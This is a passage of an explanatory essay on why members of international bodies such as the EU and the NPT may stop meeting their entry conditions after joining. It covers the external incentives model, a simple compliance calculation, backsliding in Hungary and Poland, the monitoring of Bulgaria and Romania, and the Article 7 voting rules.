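# When members of an international body stop meeting its entry conditions

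## How joining uses up the leverage of membership

Many international organisations and treaties have entry conditions, things that a state must do or accept before it can become a member. To qualify, a government may rebuild its court system, open its markets or agree to inspections. The organisation has membership leverage only until accession, the act by which the state becomes a member, because after that it can no longer refuse. The new member's reforms are just as burdensome to keep as they were before, but the government already has the membership it made them to get. Whether it keeps complying now depends on what the other members would do if it stopped, and how likely they are to do it.

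Viviane Reding, then justice commissioner of the European Union (EU), told the European Parliament that the EU is very strict about the rule of law while a state is joining, but that afterwards "we appear not to have any instrument" for checking on it, according to EUbusiness' *Hungary, Romania show need for new EU rule of law benchmark*. EU politicians and scholars call this the Copenhagen dilemma, after the city where the EU's leaders agreed the entry conditions.

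### Vetting before entry, inspection after it

The EU is a union of 27 states with a common market, a common budget and shared laws that its own court enforces. In June 1993 the European Council, the regular meeting of the Union's national leaders, promised membership to the associated countries of Central and Eastern Europe that wanted it, and set the terms (European Council, 1993). These Copenhagen criteria require stable institutions that guarantee democracy, the rule of law, human rights and the protection of minorities; a working market economy that can withstand competition inside the Union; and the ability to take on the obligations of membership. The leaders also reserved the right to consider the Union's own capacity to absorb new members, which candidates could do little to change.

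Candidates then spend years showing that they qualify. Croatia, for example, opened talks in 2005 and joined in 2013. The EU divides the talks into chapters and sets benchmarks for opening and closing each one. *The Europeanization of Eastern Europe* (Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier, 2017) describes the newer practice, in which the chapters on the rule of law open at the start and stay open until the end. The Commission, the EU's executive, can hold back other chapters if a candidate makes too little progress on the rule of law.

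The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, has no such candidacy. It forbids every party to acquire nuclear weapons, except the states that had built and exploded one before 1967. Article IX lets any state accede at any time, and nobody examines the applicant first, according to the text in *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. After a non-nuclear-weapon state joins, Article III obliges it to accept safeguards, the declarations, accounting and inspections by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that nuclear material does not go into weapons. A late joiner must start negotiating its safeguards agreement by the day it accedes, and the agreement must be in force within eighteen months of the start of negotiations. So a state can lawfully be a party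 for up to eighteen months before these safeguards apply to it.

The IAEA is a separate body with its own membership and a light entry test. Its governing board recommends an applicant, and its General Conference approves it. Under the IAEA's statute, both must determine that the state is "able and willing" to carry out a member's obligations.

An EU member therefore relapses by undoing a reform, whereas an NPT party does so by obstructing or misleading the inspectors it agreed to accept. The NPT also never had much leverage over entry, since it turns nobody away. The leverage its text does create comes from nuclear trade. Parties may not supply fissionable material, or the special equipment for processing it, to any non-nuclear-weapon state unless the material is under safeguards. Other states can cut off this supply long after a state has joined, but they cannot take back its admission.

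### What counts as backsliding

A member backslides when it undoes, in law or in practice, what it did to join. Several other things resemble backsliding but call for different remedies.

A state that hides a weapons laboratory from the day it joins has cheated, but it has undone nothing. Inspectors have to find the laboratory before anyone can respond. Backsliding often happens in the open, through published laws and budget votes, and there the difficulty is the response. (A member can of course dismantle a reform in secret, and then both descriptions fit.)

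It is harder to tell whether a state is unable to comply or unwilling. *Compliance after Conditionality* (Sedelmeier, 2016) describes two schools of thought on why states break international rules. The enforcement school points to the burden that the rules place on people at home, and the management school to weak administration. Penalties might help in the first case, while a state in the second needs money and trained staff. Petra Bárd and four co-authors make a similar distinction in a paper for the Centre for European Policy Studies, a think tank, as summarised by Democracy Digest. They contrast a country that respects the rule of law but makes individual mistakes or cannot solve chronic problems such as corruption with one under "constitutional capture", where the courts, the ombudsman and the media all cease to check the government. They use "backsliding" to mean the process of moving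 towards capture.

A member may also disagree in good faith about what a rule means. This is a legal dispute until a court or board with authority over the question decides it. A government that then ignores the decision can no longer cite the dispute as a defense. Withdrawal is a member's own decision to leave. Under the NPT, a state must give three months' notice and state the extraordinary events behind its decision. Withdrawal then ends its obligations, whereas backsliding breaks them.

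Suppose a state created an independent nuclear regulator in order to join. After accession, its parliament leaves the law alone but cuts the regulator's budget every year until inspectors stop visiting plants. The state's laws still meet the entry conditions, but the definition of backsliding also covers practice. The cuts therefore count as backsliding, but only if the regulator once did its job and the government could have kept funding it. If the treasury cut every agency by a third in a recession, "incapacity" is the better word. If only the regulator lost money while the ministry above it grew, incapacity is a weak explanation. Offering outside funds is probably a better way to tell the two cases apart than investigating motives, since a government that is only short of money has little reason to refuse.

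The requirement that the regulator once did its job separates relapse from poor vetting. Bruin (2026), in *De jure compliance, de facto resistance*, argues that elites in the Western Balkan and Eastern European candidate states pass the laws the EU asks for while keeping control of the institutions those laws are meant to free. If such a state joined and its regulator turned out never to have done its job, the fault would lie in the vetting, and the state would not have relapsed. Evidence of relapse must also show that the work is no longer getting done, since a shrinking office proves little by itself. Sedelmeier notes that the members that joined in 2004 scaled back, to varying degrees, the special units they had built to put EU law into effect, yet most of them drew fewer infringement decisions from the Commission than almost any older member.

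### The external incentives model

The best-known account of why leverage fades comes from the political scientists Frank Schimmelfennig and Ulrich Sedelmeier. Their paper *Governance by Conditionality* (2004) drew on case studies from many countries and policy areas in Central and Eastern Europe, and concluded that an "external incentives model" best explained when candidates adopted EU rules. The model treats accession as a bargain in which the EU offers a reward and sets conditions for it. A government accepts if the reward outweighs the domestic drawbacks of meeting the conditions. If it then fails to meet them, the EU withholds the reward but usually imposes no further penalty.

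A government will do more to meet entry conditions when the reward is large and near. Full membership brings more money than looser association, as well as a vote, but it is a weaker incentive if it is decades away. Clear conditions also help, because vague ones make it easier to delay.

For the EU's conditions to be credible, a candidate has to believe both that the EU will refuse it if it does not reform and that the EU will admit it if it does. Strengthening one belief can weaken the other. If the EU has little need of a candidate, its threat to refuse is convincing, but the candidate may doubt that it will ever get in. As the EU invests in preparing a candidate during the talks, the promise of admission becomes more convincing and the threat of refusal less so. Steunenberg and Dimitrova (2007), in *Compliance in the EU enlargement process*, modelled the talks as a bargaining game and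 found that conditionality, the practice of making a benefit depend on conditions, loses much of its force once the EU fixes the accession date. From then on, they report, the EU accepts the candidate's reforms as sufficient. Leverage therefore starts to run out before accession. This finding is consistent with the claim that rewards have the most influence when they are near, if nearness helps only while refusal is still possible. Steunenberg and Dimitrova interpret the EU's habit of breaking the process into many stages, each with its own conditions, as an attempt to keep candidates unsure of the date.

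Domestic cost is another factor. A reform can lose a government an election or a coalition partner, hurt groups that have the power to block it, or require officials the state does not have. *The External Incentives Model Embedded* (Buscaneanu and Li, 2024) separates the costs of domestic transformation from regulatory costs. The distinction matters after accession too. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier expect political conditions to cost governments more than market rules do, because political conditions are more likely to threaten a government's hold on office.

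Croatia and Macedonia provide some specific evidence for the model. When the EU made the start of Croatia's membership talks depend on the arrest of Ante Gotovina, a general suspected of war crimes, Croatia cooperated with the international tribunal that wanted him. In December 2010, as the talks neared their end, it arrested a former prime minister from the governing party. Macedonia's adoption of EU rules slowed from 2010, after Greece began blocking its talks in 2009 in a dispute over the country's name. But in their 2017 paper, Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier review existing studies without adding a new test, and they concede that some of the failures have too many causes to separate. In Bosnia and Kosovo, for example, the reward was distant, compliance was politically difficult at home and the state was weak.

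In Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier's word, a state that has joined the EU has "consumed" the reward of membership. The EU can then only take things away from it, and even the largest sanctions harm a member far less than refusal would have harmed a candidate. In *Safeguarding the rule of law and solving the Copenhagen dilemma*, Reding (2013) complained that the EU lacked tools between political persuasion and the "nuclear option" of suspending a member's rights. On this model, compliance should weaken after accession, especially where sanctions are least believable and the rules threaten a government's hold on power, as in Hungary after 2010 and Poland after 2015.

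### A model with four quantities

The simple arithmetic model below uses invented values to illustrate how much the choice changes. It does not estimate anything about a real organisation. Koenig and Maeder (2014) already used the idea behind it, treating EU members as players who try to anticipate whether the Commission is able and willing to punish them.

Suppose a government gains B a year from membership and loses C a year by complying with the rules. Let p be the government's own estimate of the probability that the other members will sanction it if it violates the rules, and let S be its loss from the sanction.

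A candidate that does not comply stays outside and gets nothing. It complies if

B > C.

A member receives B in either case. If it complies it keeps B − C, and if it violates it can expect B − pS. So it complies only if

pS ≥ C.

The second condition no longer includes B, the value of membership, except for any part of it that the sanction can take away. However valuable membership is, it gives a member no reason to comply unless the other members can and will take that value away.

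If B = 10 and C = 3, the candidate has ample reason to comply. If the heaviest sanction available to use against a member removes one year's benefits, then S = 10, and the member complies only if the probability p that a violation draws the full penalty is at least 0.3. If the sanction removes only 2, the member won't comply at any probability, because even a certain loss of 2 is less than C.

Permanent expulsion changes the calculation, because it takes away every later year as well. Let d be the yearly discount factor, the weight that a government gives to next year's benefits relative to this year's, and set it at 0.9. Compliance for ever is worth

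(B − C) / (1 − d) = 7 / 0.1 = 70.

A violator collects the full 10 each year until the others expel it. It survives each year with probability 1 − p, so violation is worth

B / (1 − d(1 − p)).

Setting the two equal gives p = (1 − d)C / d(B − C) = 0.3 / 6.3, or about 0.05. A chance of one in twenty is now enough, compared with nearly one in three before, because an expelled state loses a future worth 70. That future begins next year, so it counts for 63 today, and C, which is 3, is about a twentieth of 63.

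The result depends heavily on d. A government that expects to lose office soon, and gives next year only half the weight of this year, needs p to be about 0.43 before the threat of expulsion deters it. The one-year sanction needed a lower p because it takes effect at once. The government must also believe the threat. Expelling a member deprives the others of a market or an ally, and if the government is sure that they will never do it, p is zero and the 63 is irrelevant.

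The model leaves out a lot, including any gain from a single violation beyond the saved cost. It also ignores habit and reputation. The offices and procedures that candidates built to absorb EU law may keep working after accession out of habit. On reputation, Sedelmeier points out that new members are under particular pressure to show that others can trust them, and he suggests that years of annual monitoring reports taught candidates to link compliance with being a good member. He adds that the monitoring also bred resentment, and he expects the lesson to hold only where a government thinks well of the EU. Some governments want the rules for their own sake, in which case C is small or even negative. Turkey's AKP (Justice and Development Party), for example, had its own reasons for the EU reforms of the early 2000s, which constrained a state establishment that it wanted to weaken.

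All of these would make members comply more than the arithmetic predicts, and the good record of most of the 2004 entrants suggests that they have some effect. The model still simplifies by treating a state as one actor with fixed costs, when the party that negotiates entry may be out of office a few years later. Independent courts may be a far greater burden to its successor than to the government that accepted them. If an election raises C from 3 to 8, membership is still worth having, but the one-year sanction now needs a probability of 0.8 to deter, and expulsion needs 0.44.

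## Did new EU members relapse after joining?

Eight post-communist states joined the EU in May 2004, and Bulgaria and Romania followed in January 2007. If their governments had kept reforming because of the prospect of membership, their records should have started to worsen soon after they joined, and in much the same way everywhere. Some observers thought this was already happening. In 2007 Freedom House, an American organisation that grades countries on political rights, warned of backsliding in the region and pointed to Poland's nationalist government, far-right parties in Slovakia's coalition and riots in Hungary.

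### The first years of membership

Levitz and Pop-Eleches (2010) checked the claim in *Why No Backsliding?*, using data on 28 post-communist countries from 1990 to 2007. They measured the yearly change in each country's Freedom House and World Bank scores for democracy and governance. Countries the EU was willing to admit had better prospects to begin with, so the regressions controlled for religious heritage, urbanisation, earlier statehood and other legacies. They also controlled for the previous year's score, because a country near the top of a scale has little room to rise.

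After these adjustments, the new members were still improving faster than countries with no prospect of joining on four of the eight measures: political and civil rights, electoral process, government effectiveness and control of corruption. Most of the leads were smaller than during candidacy. The lead on control of corruption fell from 0.122 points a year during candidacy to 0.086 after entry. On the rule of law it fell from 0.088 to 0.053, which is too small to distinguish statistically from zero. The new members did worse than the others only on political stability, and that estimate was weak too. Levitz and Pop-Eleches described the pattern as "coasting along".

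The data have two weaknesses. Freedom House raised almost all the new members' scores in the year they joined, for no apparent reason other than their joining. The series also covers at most four years of membership, and only one for Bulgaria and Romania. There may have been less to undo than people assumed, because the estimated effect of conditionality before entry was much weaker after adjusting for the EU's tendency to pick promising countries.

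To explain why reforms held, Levitz and Pop-Eleches looked at the other ties between new and old members. Countries that received more aid from the Commission later improved more in government effectiveness, but not in corruption or the rule of law. Trade with the EU was associated with better democracy scores and less corruption, and foreign travel with less corruption and stronger rule of law. These are correlations, and a country that is improving for other reasons may also trade more and have citizens who travel more. A survey of 1,200 Bulgarians in July 2008 suggests how travel might matter. Respondents with more experience of the West did not rate Bulgarian officials as more corrupt than other respondents did, but they were less satisfied with the government's response to corruption. Only 8% of respondents thought the EU's influence in Bulgaria had fallen since accession, and 54% thought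 it had grown.

Infringements of EU law are another measure of relapse. Sedelmeier compared infringement decisions only up to 2010, but Börzel and Sedelmeier (2017), in *Larger and more law abiding?*, extended the comparison to 2015 and to every enlargement since 1973. They counted reasoned opinions, the formal notices the Commission sends when it believes a state is breaking EU law and informal talks have failed, and divided each new member's total by that of the median older member. Greece, Spain and Portugal, which joined in the 1980s without this kind of conditionality, had more than twice as many as the median older member by their sixth year. The eastern entrants had fewer than the median throughout their first decade. Börzel and Sedelmeier credit conditionality for the difference, but their regressions only partly support this. The effect is clear when they use absolute numbers of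 infringements and disappears when they measure each country's infringements relative to the older members' median.

A government might also copy a directive into national law and then not apply it. Ademmer (2018), in *Capitalist diversity and compliance*, summarizes the research as showing that the eastern members are good at passing EU law but struggle to put it into practice. Börzel and Sedelmeier doubt that this explains the good figures. They cite a study of 24 directives that found the gap between law and practice was no wider in the new members than in the old ones, except in social policy.

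Hungary ranked in the middle of the eastern group on these counts, and Poland became one of the worst performers in the EU. Neither ranking has much to do with what the two governments did to their courts. EU law mostly covers matters such as product standards, state subsidies and pollution, and a government can follow nearly all of it while taking control of the institutions that are supposed to check its power. Börzel and Sedelmeier think such governments have good reason to do both, since following ordinary EU law preserves the benefits of membership and sanctions over democracy are hard to mobilise.

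### What Hungary and Poland undid

Fidesz, the nationalist party led by Viktor Orbán, won Hungary's election in April 2010 with 53% of the vote. With its small ally, it held 68% of the seats in the single-chamber parliament, more than the two-thirds needed to change the constitution. By the end of the year it had passed media laws that placed broadcasters, newspapers and websites under a new Media Council. Fidesz nominated all the council's members, who serve nine-year terms.

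In April 2011 Hungary's governing parties adopted a new constitution with only their own votes. It took effect on 1 January 2012, along with a cut in the retirement age for judges from 70 to 62 that forced out more than 200 of them, many in senior posts. An election law of December 2011 reduced parliament from 386 seats to 199, abolished the second round of voting and redrew the districts. At the next election, in 2014, Fidesz's share of the vote fell to 45%, but it still won two-thirds of the seats. The government had meanwhile placed many rules in "cardinal" laws, which a successor could amend only with a two-thirds majority.

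Poland's Law and Justice party (PiS), led by Jarosław Kaczyński, won 38% of the vote in October 2015. This gave it a majority in parliament but far too few seats to amend the constitution, so PiS relied on ordinary laws and on refusing to carry out rulings. It started with the Constitutional Tribunal, the court that can strike down legislation. The outgoing parliament had just elected five judges to the Tribunal, two of them to seats that would not fall vacant until after its term. President Andrzej Duda, who came from PiS, refused to swear in any of the five, and in December the new parliament elected five others. The Tribunal held that three of the original elections were valid, but Duda still did not swear those judges in. In March 2016 the government declined to publish a judgment against its law on how the Tribunal worked. By the end of that year, a judge chosen by PiS presided over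 the court.

Two laws of December 2017 extended the changes to the rest of the judiciary. One let parliament choose 15 members of the National Council of the Judiciary, the body that nominates new judges. Poland's judges had previously elected those members. The other law lowered the Supreme Court's retirement age from 70 to 65 and created a disciplinary chamber that could punish judges anywhere in the country. The chamber's members were nominated by the new council. A further law in early 2020 made it an offence for judges to question the status of colleagues appointed on the new council's nomination.

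The Economist Intelligence Unit, a research company, grades democracies out of ten. In its first index, for 2006, Hungary scored 7.53 and Poland 7.30. Hungary's score fell to 6.50 in 2021 and was 6.51 in 2024, before the 2026 election. Poland's fell to a low of 6.62 in 2019 and recovered to 7.40 by 2024, the year after PiS lost power. The index averages sixty questions, including some on turnout and political culture, so political capture of the courts, which affects only a few of them, lowers the score only slightly. Hungary fell further on a narrower measure, dropping from 23rd in the world for press freedom in 2010 to 68th, according to Gonzalez Lucioni's *How Hungary and Serbia expose the EU's enlargement vulnerabilities*.

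### Why these two countries

Hungary's relapse began six years after accession and Poland's eleven, but most of the other 2004 entrants did not relapse. The EU lost the leverage of membership over all of them at the same time, so that loss cannot explain why Hungary and Poland differed from the rest. It may still have been necessary for their relapse, because accession removed one reason to keep reforms. Before accession, according to the Heinrich Böll Foundation (2014), parties that had opposed reforms tended to keep them when they returned to office because they feared that voters would punish them for endangering entry.

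Hungary provides a rough before-and-after comparison. In 1994, the year the country applied to join, a coalition of Socialists and liberals won 72% of the seats, more than Fidesz would have in 2010. The coalition made it harder to replace the constitution by passing an amendment that required four-fifths of parliament to agree on how to draft a new one, and it did not write one on its own. Fidesz repealed the requirement in 2010. The two governments wanted different things, so the comparison cannot show how much of the earlier restraint came from the wish to join the EU.

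A party's control of parliament explains the timing better. Kaczyński's party had already governed from 2005 to 2007, soon after accession, when the EU had as little membership leverage as in 2015. But it depended on two unreliable coalition partners and lost an early election. One interviewee told Levitz and Pop-Eleches that about 80% of Polish voters in Britain had opposed the coalition, which other Europeans mocked as the "silly government". In 2015 PiS had its own majority and the presidency, and it moved against the Tribunal within weeks. In *The Anatomy of Democratic Backsliding*, Haggard and Kaufman (2021) examined sixteen cases on four continents and identified three main causes: the ruler's control of the legislature, polarisation and the gradual pace of abuses. The Polish case shows that backsliding does not require a supermajority, which mostly determines whether a government can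 rewrite the constitution or has to work around it.

PiS had also had five years to watch Hungary. In 2011 Kaczyński promised supporters that they would one day have "Budapest in Warsaw", and by 2015 Fidesz had won a second term without Hungary losing any of its membership rights. Each time a neighbour's violation goes unpunished, a government has reason to think sanctions are less likely. If PiS reasoned this way, the deterrent weakened gradually over several years after accession, which would fit the late dates of relapse better than a sudden loss of deterrence in 2004.

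Haglund, Schulze and Vangelov (2022), in *Hungary's Slide toward Autocracy*, also argue that the EU's loss of leverage is not enough to explain the slide. In their account, the 2008 financial crisis strengthened competition from the far right and pushed Fidesz towards nationalism, while weak sanctions left it free to act. But the crisis cannot be the whole explanation either, because Latvia's economy shrank about twice as much as Hungary's in 2009 and its government did not take over the courts. Haglund and colleagues find the same conditions in Serbia, which is still a candidate, so a country can evidently slide while the EU can still refuse to admit it, at least when admission looks distant.

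They partly blame how the EU vetted candidates. It required formal compliance, such as the right laws and institutions, but did not wait to see whether politicians had come to accept the limits these placed on them. One result from Levitz and Pop-Eleches supports this more than they suggest. Candidacy had no statistically significant effect on their measure of legal frameworks and judicial independence, the area in which Hungary and Poland later relapsed. The estimates were positive but very imprecise, so this is weak evidence. Sedelmeier also cites research which found that candidates passed the mass of EU law by centralising work in the executive and using fast-track procedures that bypassed parliament. Governments may have kept these habits after joining.

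However, the EU and most scholars considered Hungary one of the best-prepared candidates. Its courts and media regulators had real power, or Fidesz would hardly have needed to replace the people in them. The argument that reform was shallow is more persuasive as a claim that these institutions lacked outside support, such as politicians in rival parties who would defend them whoever was in power, than as a claim that they never worked.

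In *The European Union's authoritarian equilibrium* (2020), the political scientist R. Daniel Kelemen offers a different kind of explanation, arguing that EU membership helps such governments survive. EU subsidies give a ruling party money to distribute, and free movement lets dissatisfied citizens leave instead of organising against it. Kelemen adds that party allies in the European Parliament protected Orbán, whose members added to their numbers. Haglund and colleagues describe how subsidies worked in Hungary, where government agencies handed out the EU's money and Fidesz built its support largely with its help.

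Kelemen points to the same two features of membership as Levitz and Pop-Eleches, money and migration, but draws the opposite conclusions about them. The disagreement is smaller than it looks. Money can give the EU leverage if it is ready to stop paying, and until the 2020s it rarely was. Emigrants can vote from abroad, as the Poles in Britain did, but they are no longer there to protest or run for office. Kelemen's account does not explain why a government relapses in the first place. Lithuania, Latvia and Romania lost a larger share of their people to emigration than Hungary did and also received large subsidies, but none produced a party like Fidesz.

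The evidence fits the view that relapse depended mainly on whether a party that wanted fewer checks on its power won control of parliament. A pending application no longer restrained such a party, and the country kept receiving the benefits of membership. If so, a country could relapse after any election that produces such a majority, however long ago it joined.

### Monitoring Bulgaria and Romania after entry

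The EU admitted Bulgaria and Romania in 2007 knowing that their courts and anti-corruption bodies were not ready. In December 2006, weeks before they joined, the Commission set up the Cooperation and Verification Mechanism (CVM) to keep some of the entry conditions in force. The Commission set each country benchmarks on judicial reform and corruption, and Bulgaria also had to meet one on organised crime. It then reported on their progress. If either country failed to meet its benchmarks, the Commission could release other members from the duty to recognise that country's court decisions, including arrest warrants. Subotić (2026), in *Towards a New Generation of Safeguard Clauses*, notes that many observers thought these penalties too weak to matter. The mechanism ended in September 2023.

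Studies of the early years found little relapse. Levitz and Pop-Eleches (2010), in *Monitoring, Money And Migrants*, found no systematic evidence that Bulgaria and Romania had backslid or that their path differed much from that of the 2004 entrants. The CVM's effect is hard to judge, because the 2004 entrants held steady in those years without it, but Bulgaria and Romania started from a lower level and might have done worse than the rest without monitoring. Milada Vachudova and Aneta Spendzharova, in SIEPS's *The EU's Cooperation and Verification Mechanism* (2012), objected that avoiding backsliding was the wrong goal for countries that had joined with extensive high-level corruption and a judiciary in a "sad state". They judged progress in catching up to be mixed.

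Compliance improved when the EU tied it to something governments wanted. *Enforcement, Incentives, and the Missing Link* (Marović and Barbullushi, 2026) identifies two such moments: the suspension of EU funds in 2008–2009, and 2022–2023, when closure of the CVM, the EU's monitoring of Bulgaria and Romania after they joined, was linked to entry into Schengen, the area without border checks. France and Germany had already written jointly in December 2010 that Schengen entry should wait for progress, though the Commission maintained throughout that Schengen and the CVM had no formal connection. Even with these incentives, Romania strengthened its anti-corruption institutions only when its politicians wanted to, while Bulgaria met benchmarks on paper and did little about corruption at the top.

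### Safeguard clauses for future members

The CVM rested on safeguard clauses, provisions in an accession treaty that allow the Commission to act against a new member that breaks the commitments it made to join. The treaties for the 2004, 2007 and 2013 entrants all had these clauses, covering the internal market and cooperation between courts and police. Subotić points out that the Commission could use them on its own initiative, without a vote by the member states, and keep its measures in place for as long as the problem lasted. But it had to introduce those measures within three years of accession. Hungary's clauses expired three years before Fidesz won the 2010 election.

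The safeguard clauses worked well when the breach was narrow. Three days before Croatia joined in July 2013, its parliament amended the law on the European arrest warrant so that Croatia would not surrender suspects for crimes committed before August 2002. In September the Commission invoked the justice clause and moved to freeze €120 million meant to prepare the country for Schengen. A week later the government agreed to bring its law back into line by January 2014. It had only one law to change, and could do so quickly and with little risk to its own position. Judicial independence is harder to restore because more laws are involved and the government has more to lose.

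In November 2025 the Commission wrote that future accession treaties "will need to contain stronger safeguards against backsliding". Two policy papers from early 2026 propose such safeguards. Subotić, of the European Policy Centre in Belgrade, proposes a clause that the Commission could activate for up to ten years. It would list the violations and penalties in advance and extend to democracy and the rule of law as a whole. Marović and Barbullushi would concentrate on the courts, prosecutors, anti-corruption enforcement and the media. A member whose performance fell would lose funds or access to arrangements such as Schengen, and would regain them when it recovered. Member states would decide by qualified majority, normally 55% of states with 65% of the population, based on a Commission assessment. That is slower than action by the Commission alone, but much easier than Article 7, the treaty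 procedure for suspending a member's rights, which requires unanimity at the decisive stage.

Both proposals use the EU's leverage before a country joins, by requiring candidates to accept a clause that makes later sanctions more likely and more severe. A ten-year clause in the 2004 treaty would have expired in May 2014. If the Commission had been willing to act, it could have used the clause during the first four years of Fidesz's rule, which included the new constitution and the change to the judges' retirement age. The clause would not have covered Poland, where PiS won its majority seventeen months after the expiry date.

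## Sanctions that depend on other members' votes: Article 7 of the EU treaty

After their safeguard clauses expired, the heaviest sanction the EU could use against Hungary and Poland was Article 7 of the Treaty on European Union. Under it, a member can lose rights, including its vote, though none ever has. The EU's governments agreed on this sanction in 1997, while preparing to admit post-communist states, and added a warning stage in 2001.

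### The procedure step by step

Article 7 protects the EU's founding values, such as democracy, equality, human rights and the rule of law. It provides for three decisions, called here the risk finding, the breach finding and the suspension.

Under Article 7(1), the Council, where a minister from each government votes, may find "a clear risk of a serious breach" of these values. One third of the member states, the European Parliament or the Commission can propose this. The Council must first hear the accused state, and the finding needs Parliament's consent and the votes of four fifths of the Council's members. The finding carries no penalty, but the Council can send the state recommendations by the same majority.

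Under Article 7(2), the European Council of national leaders may find "a serious and persistent breach" only by unanimous decision. The Commission or a third of the member states must propose the finding. Parliament cannot propose it but must consent to it. The *Consolidated version of the Treaty on European Union* does not require a finding of risk first, although the Council's guide, *Article 7 procedures*, describes the risk stage as a dialogue that takes place before matters escalate.

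After a breach is found, Article 7(3) lets the Council vote by qualified majority to suspend "certain of the rights" of membership. The Council must consider the effects on people and companies, and the state must still meet its obligations. The Council can later change or lift the suspension, also by qualified majority.

Article 354 of a companion treaty, the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (2020), excludes the accused state from the vote and from the total used to calculate a third or four fifths of the members. In a union of 27, that leaves 26 voters, and nine of them can make a proposal.

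| Decision | Who votes | Majority | Votes needed out of 26 | Enough to block |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk finding, 7(1) | Ministers in the Council | Four fifths | 21 | 6 |
| Breach finding, 7(2) | Leaders in the European Council | Unanimity | No vote against | 1 |
| Suspension, 7(3) | Ministers in the Council | 72% of states with 65% of their population | 19 | 8, or states with over 35% of the population |

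A suspension needs the votes of 72% of states instead of the usual 55%, because the treaties set a higher threshold when the Council is not acting on a Commission proposal. A minister who abstains on a risk finding helps to defeat it, since 21 governments have to vote in favour. But under Article 354, abstentions do not prevent a breach finding, so a leader with doubts can let it pass without supporting it. Parliament gives its consent by two thirds of the votes cast, which must also be a majority of all its members.

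Even a state that lost its vote would remain a member. The EU treaties contain no procedure for expulsion, and Article 50 lets a state leave only by its own decision. The EU therefore cannot threaten permanent expulsion, although in the earlier calculation a one-in-twenty chance of it was enough to deter a government that cared about the future.

### Fifteen hearings and no vote

The Commission opened the case against Poland on 20 December 2017, after two years of talks with the PiS government. Its proposal covered seven subjects, all about the courts, including the Constitutional Tribunal, the Supreme Court and the new system for disciplining judges. The Council heard Poland three times in 2018 and then not again for two and a half years. It held one hearing a year from 2021 to 2023, according to *Article 7 TEU on the Agenda of the Council's Rotating Presidency* (Coman and Thinus, 2024),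 which draws on interviews with diplomats and officials involved in the procedure. PiS left office in December 2023.

Parliament opened the case against Hungary in September 2018, by 448 votes to 197 with 48 abstentions. Hungary sued, arguing that Parliament should have counted the abstentions as votes cast, which would have put the majority just below two thirds. The EU's Court of Justice dismissed the suit in June 2021. Parliament's proposal covered twelve subjects, from elections and the courts to academic freedom and the rights of migrants. One legal expert told Coman and Thinus that this wide scope was a mistake, because a few well-supported points would have been more useful than hundreds, some of them questionable.

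Hungary's first hearing came a year after Parliament's vote. Austria and Romania, which held the Council's six-month rotating chair in the meantime, attributed the delay to the breadth of the proposal and to Hungary's lawsuit. The ninth hearing took place in October 2025 (Agence Europe, *Hungary continues to reject concerns, laments Marie Bjerre*). Orbán lost power in the election six months later.

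The Council did not vote on a risk finding in either case. The day before Hungary's eighth hearing, a senior EU official said the item was not up for decision, according to Adnkronos' *Hungary, EU sources, no decision tomorrow on art. 7* (2025). LB.ua's *ЗМІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Euronews report, notes that these are the only two Article 7 procedures in the EU's history and that neither reached the sanctions stage.

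The rules for hearings, which the Council approved in July 2019, leave governments little room to debate. At a first hearing, the accused government can speak for an hour. The other governments may each ask up to two questions on each issue, with two minutes for a question and ten for the answer. They can ask follow-up questions but cannot debate the answers, and the accused government can make closing remarks of any length. One diplomat complained to Coman and Thinus that one "cannot react". Parliament may not attend, even though it brought the case against Hungary, so the government chairing the Council presents Parliament's position.

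Hearings lasted at most two or three hours and became shorter over time. Diplomats attributed this to the lack of progress and to positions that nobody expected to change. The public learned little about the hearings. Statewatch (2019), a group that monitors civil liberties in Europe, quotes the Council's public record of Poland's second hearing, which consists of a few sentences about an "in-depth exchange" on the Commission's concerns.

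Some governments avoided even a hearing by scheduling a "state of play", a shorter, less formal update from the Commission. Germany used this format in 2020, when the pandemic prevented ministers from meeting in person. Hungary later persuaded Slovenia, which chaired the Council in the second half of 2021, to replace a planned hearing with an update.

### Mutual shielding

Hungary and Poland had promised to protect each other. In January 2016, almost two years before the Commission opened its case, Orbán said that Hungary would never support EU sanctions against Poland. After Parliament's vote in September 2018, Poland's foreign ministry announced that Poland would vote against any sanctions on Hungary. Such an exchange is called mutual shielding. It appeals to governments at risk of sanctions because a single vote against defeats a breach finding, so each government needs only one reliable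 partner.

Hungary gained another possible protector when Robert Fico returned as Slovakia's prime minister in October 2023, about seven weeks before PiS left office and Hungary lost Poland's protection. Fico said the following January that he would not agree to punish Hungary. In February 2026 the Romanian newspaper Libertatea, in *Asul din mâneca lui Orbán* ("The ace up Orbán's sleeve"), reported that sanctions were impossible as long as Fico supported Orbán. Fico never had to vote on the matter, so nobody knows whether he would have opposed all the other leaders. Slovakia also had less need than Poland of a Hungarian veto in return, because it faced no Article 7 procedure itself.

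Unanimity is fragile even when nobody has made a promise. Suppose that each of the 26 voters has a 5% chance of shielding the accused state, and that each decides independently. The chance that none of them does so is

0.95²⁶ ≈ 0.26.

If each government has a 2% chance of shielding the accused, a breach finding succeeds about 59% of the time. For a 90% chance of success, that figure would have to fall to about 0.4%. The four-fifths rule for a risk finding allows far more dissent. If each government has a 5% chance of shielding the accused, the six or more needed to block the finding would do so only about once in 600 votes. At 10% each, a risk finding would still pass 96% of the time, while a breach finding would pass only 6% of the time.

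In the earlier example, a sanction that took away a full year's benefits deterred a government only if the sanction had at least a 30% chance of being imposed. The chance here is only 26%, even assuming that someone makes the proposal, Parliament consents and the Council then agrees to a suspension.

Real governments don't decide independently, and this can matter more than the exact percentage. An accused government can approach the partner most likely to help and offer something in return. If one state is certain to shield it and the other 25 are certain not to, the average chance of shielding is below 4%, but the breach finding always fails. But a leader who would cast the only veto comes under pressure from 25 others and may give in. If all 26 always decided alike, with a 5% chance that they would all shield the accused, the finding would succeed 95% of the time. So if each state has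 a 5% chance of shielding the accused, the finding could succeed anywhere from 0% to 95% of the time.

### Could the EU bar two accused states from both votes?

From September 2018 until PiS left office, Hungary and Poland each faced an Article 7 procedure, and each could block the suspension of the other's vote by vetoing the required breach finding. In 2016, the legal scholar Kim Lane Scheppele had suggested getting around this by proceeding against both states together and excluding both from voting in either case.

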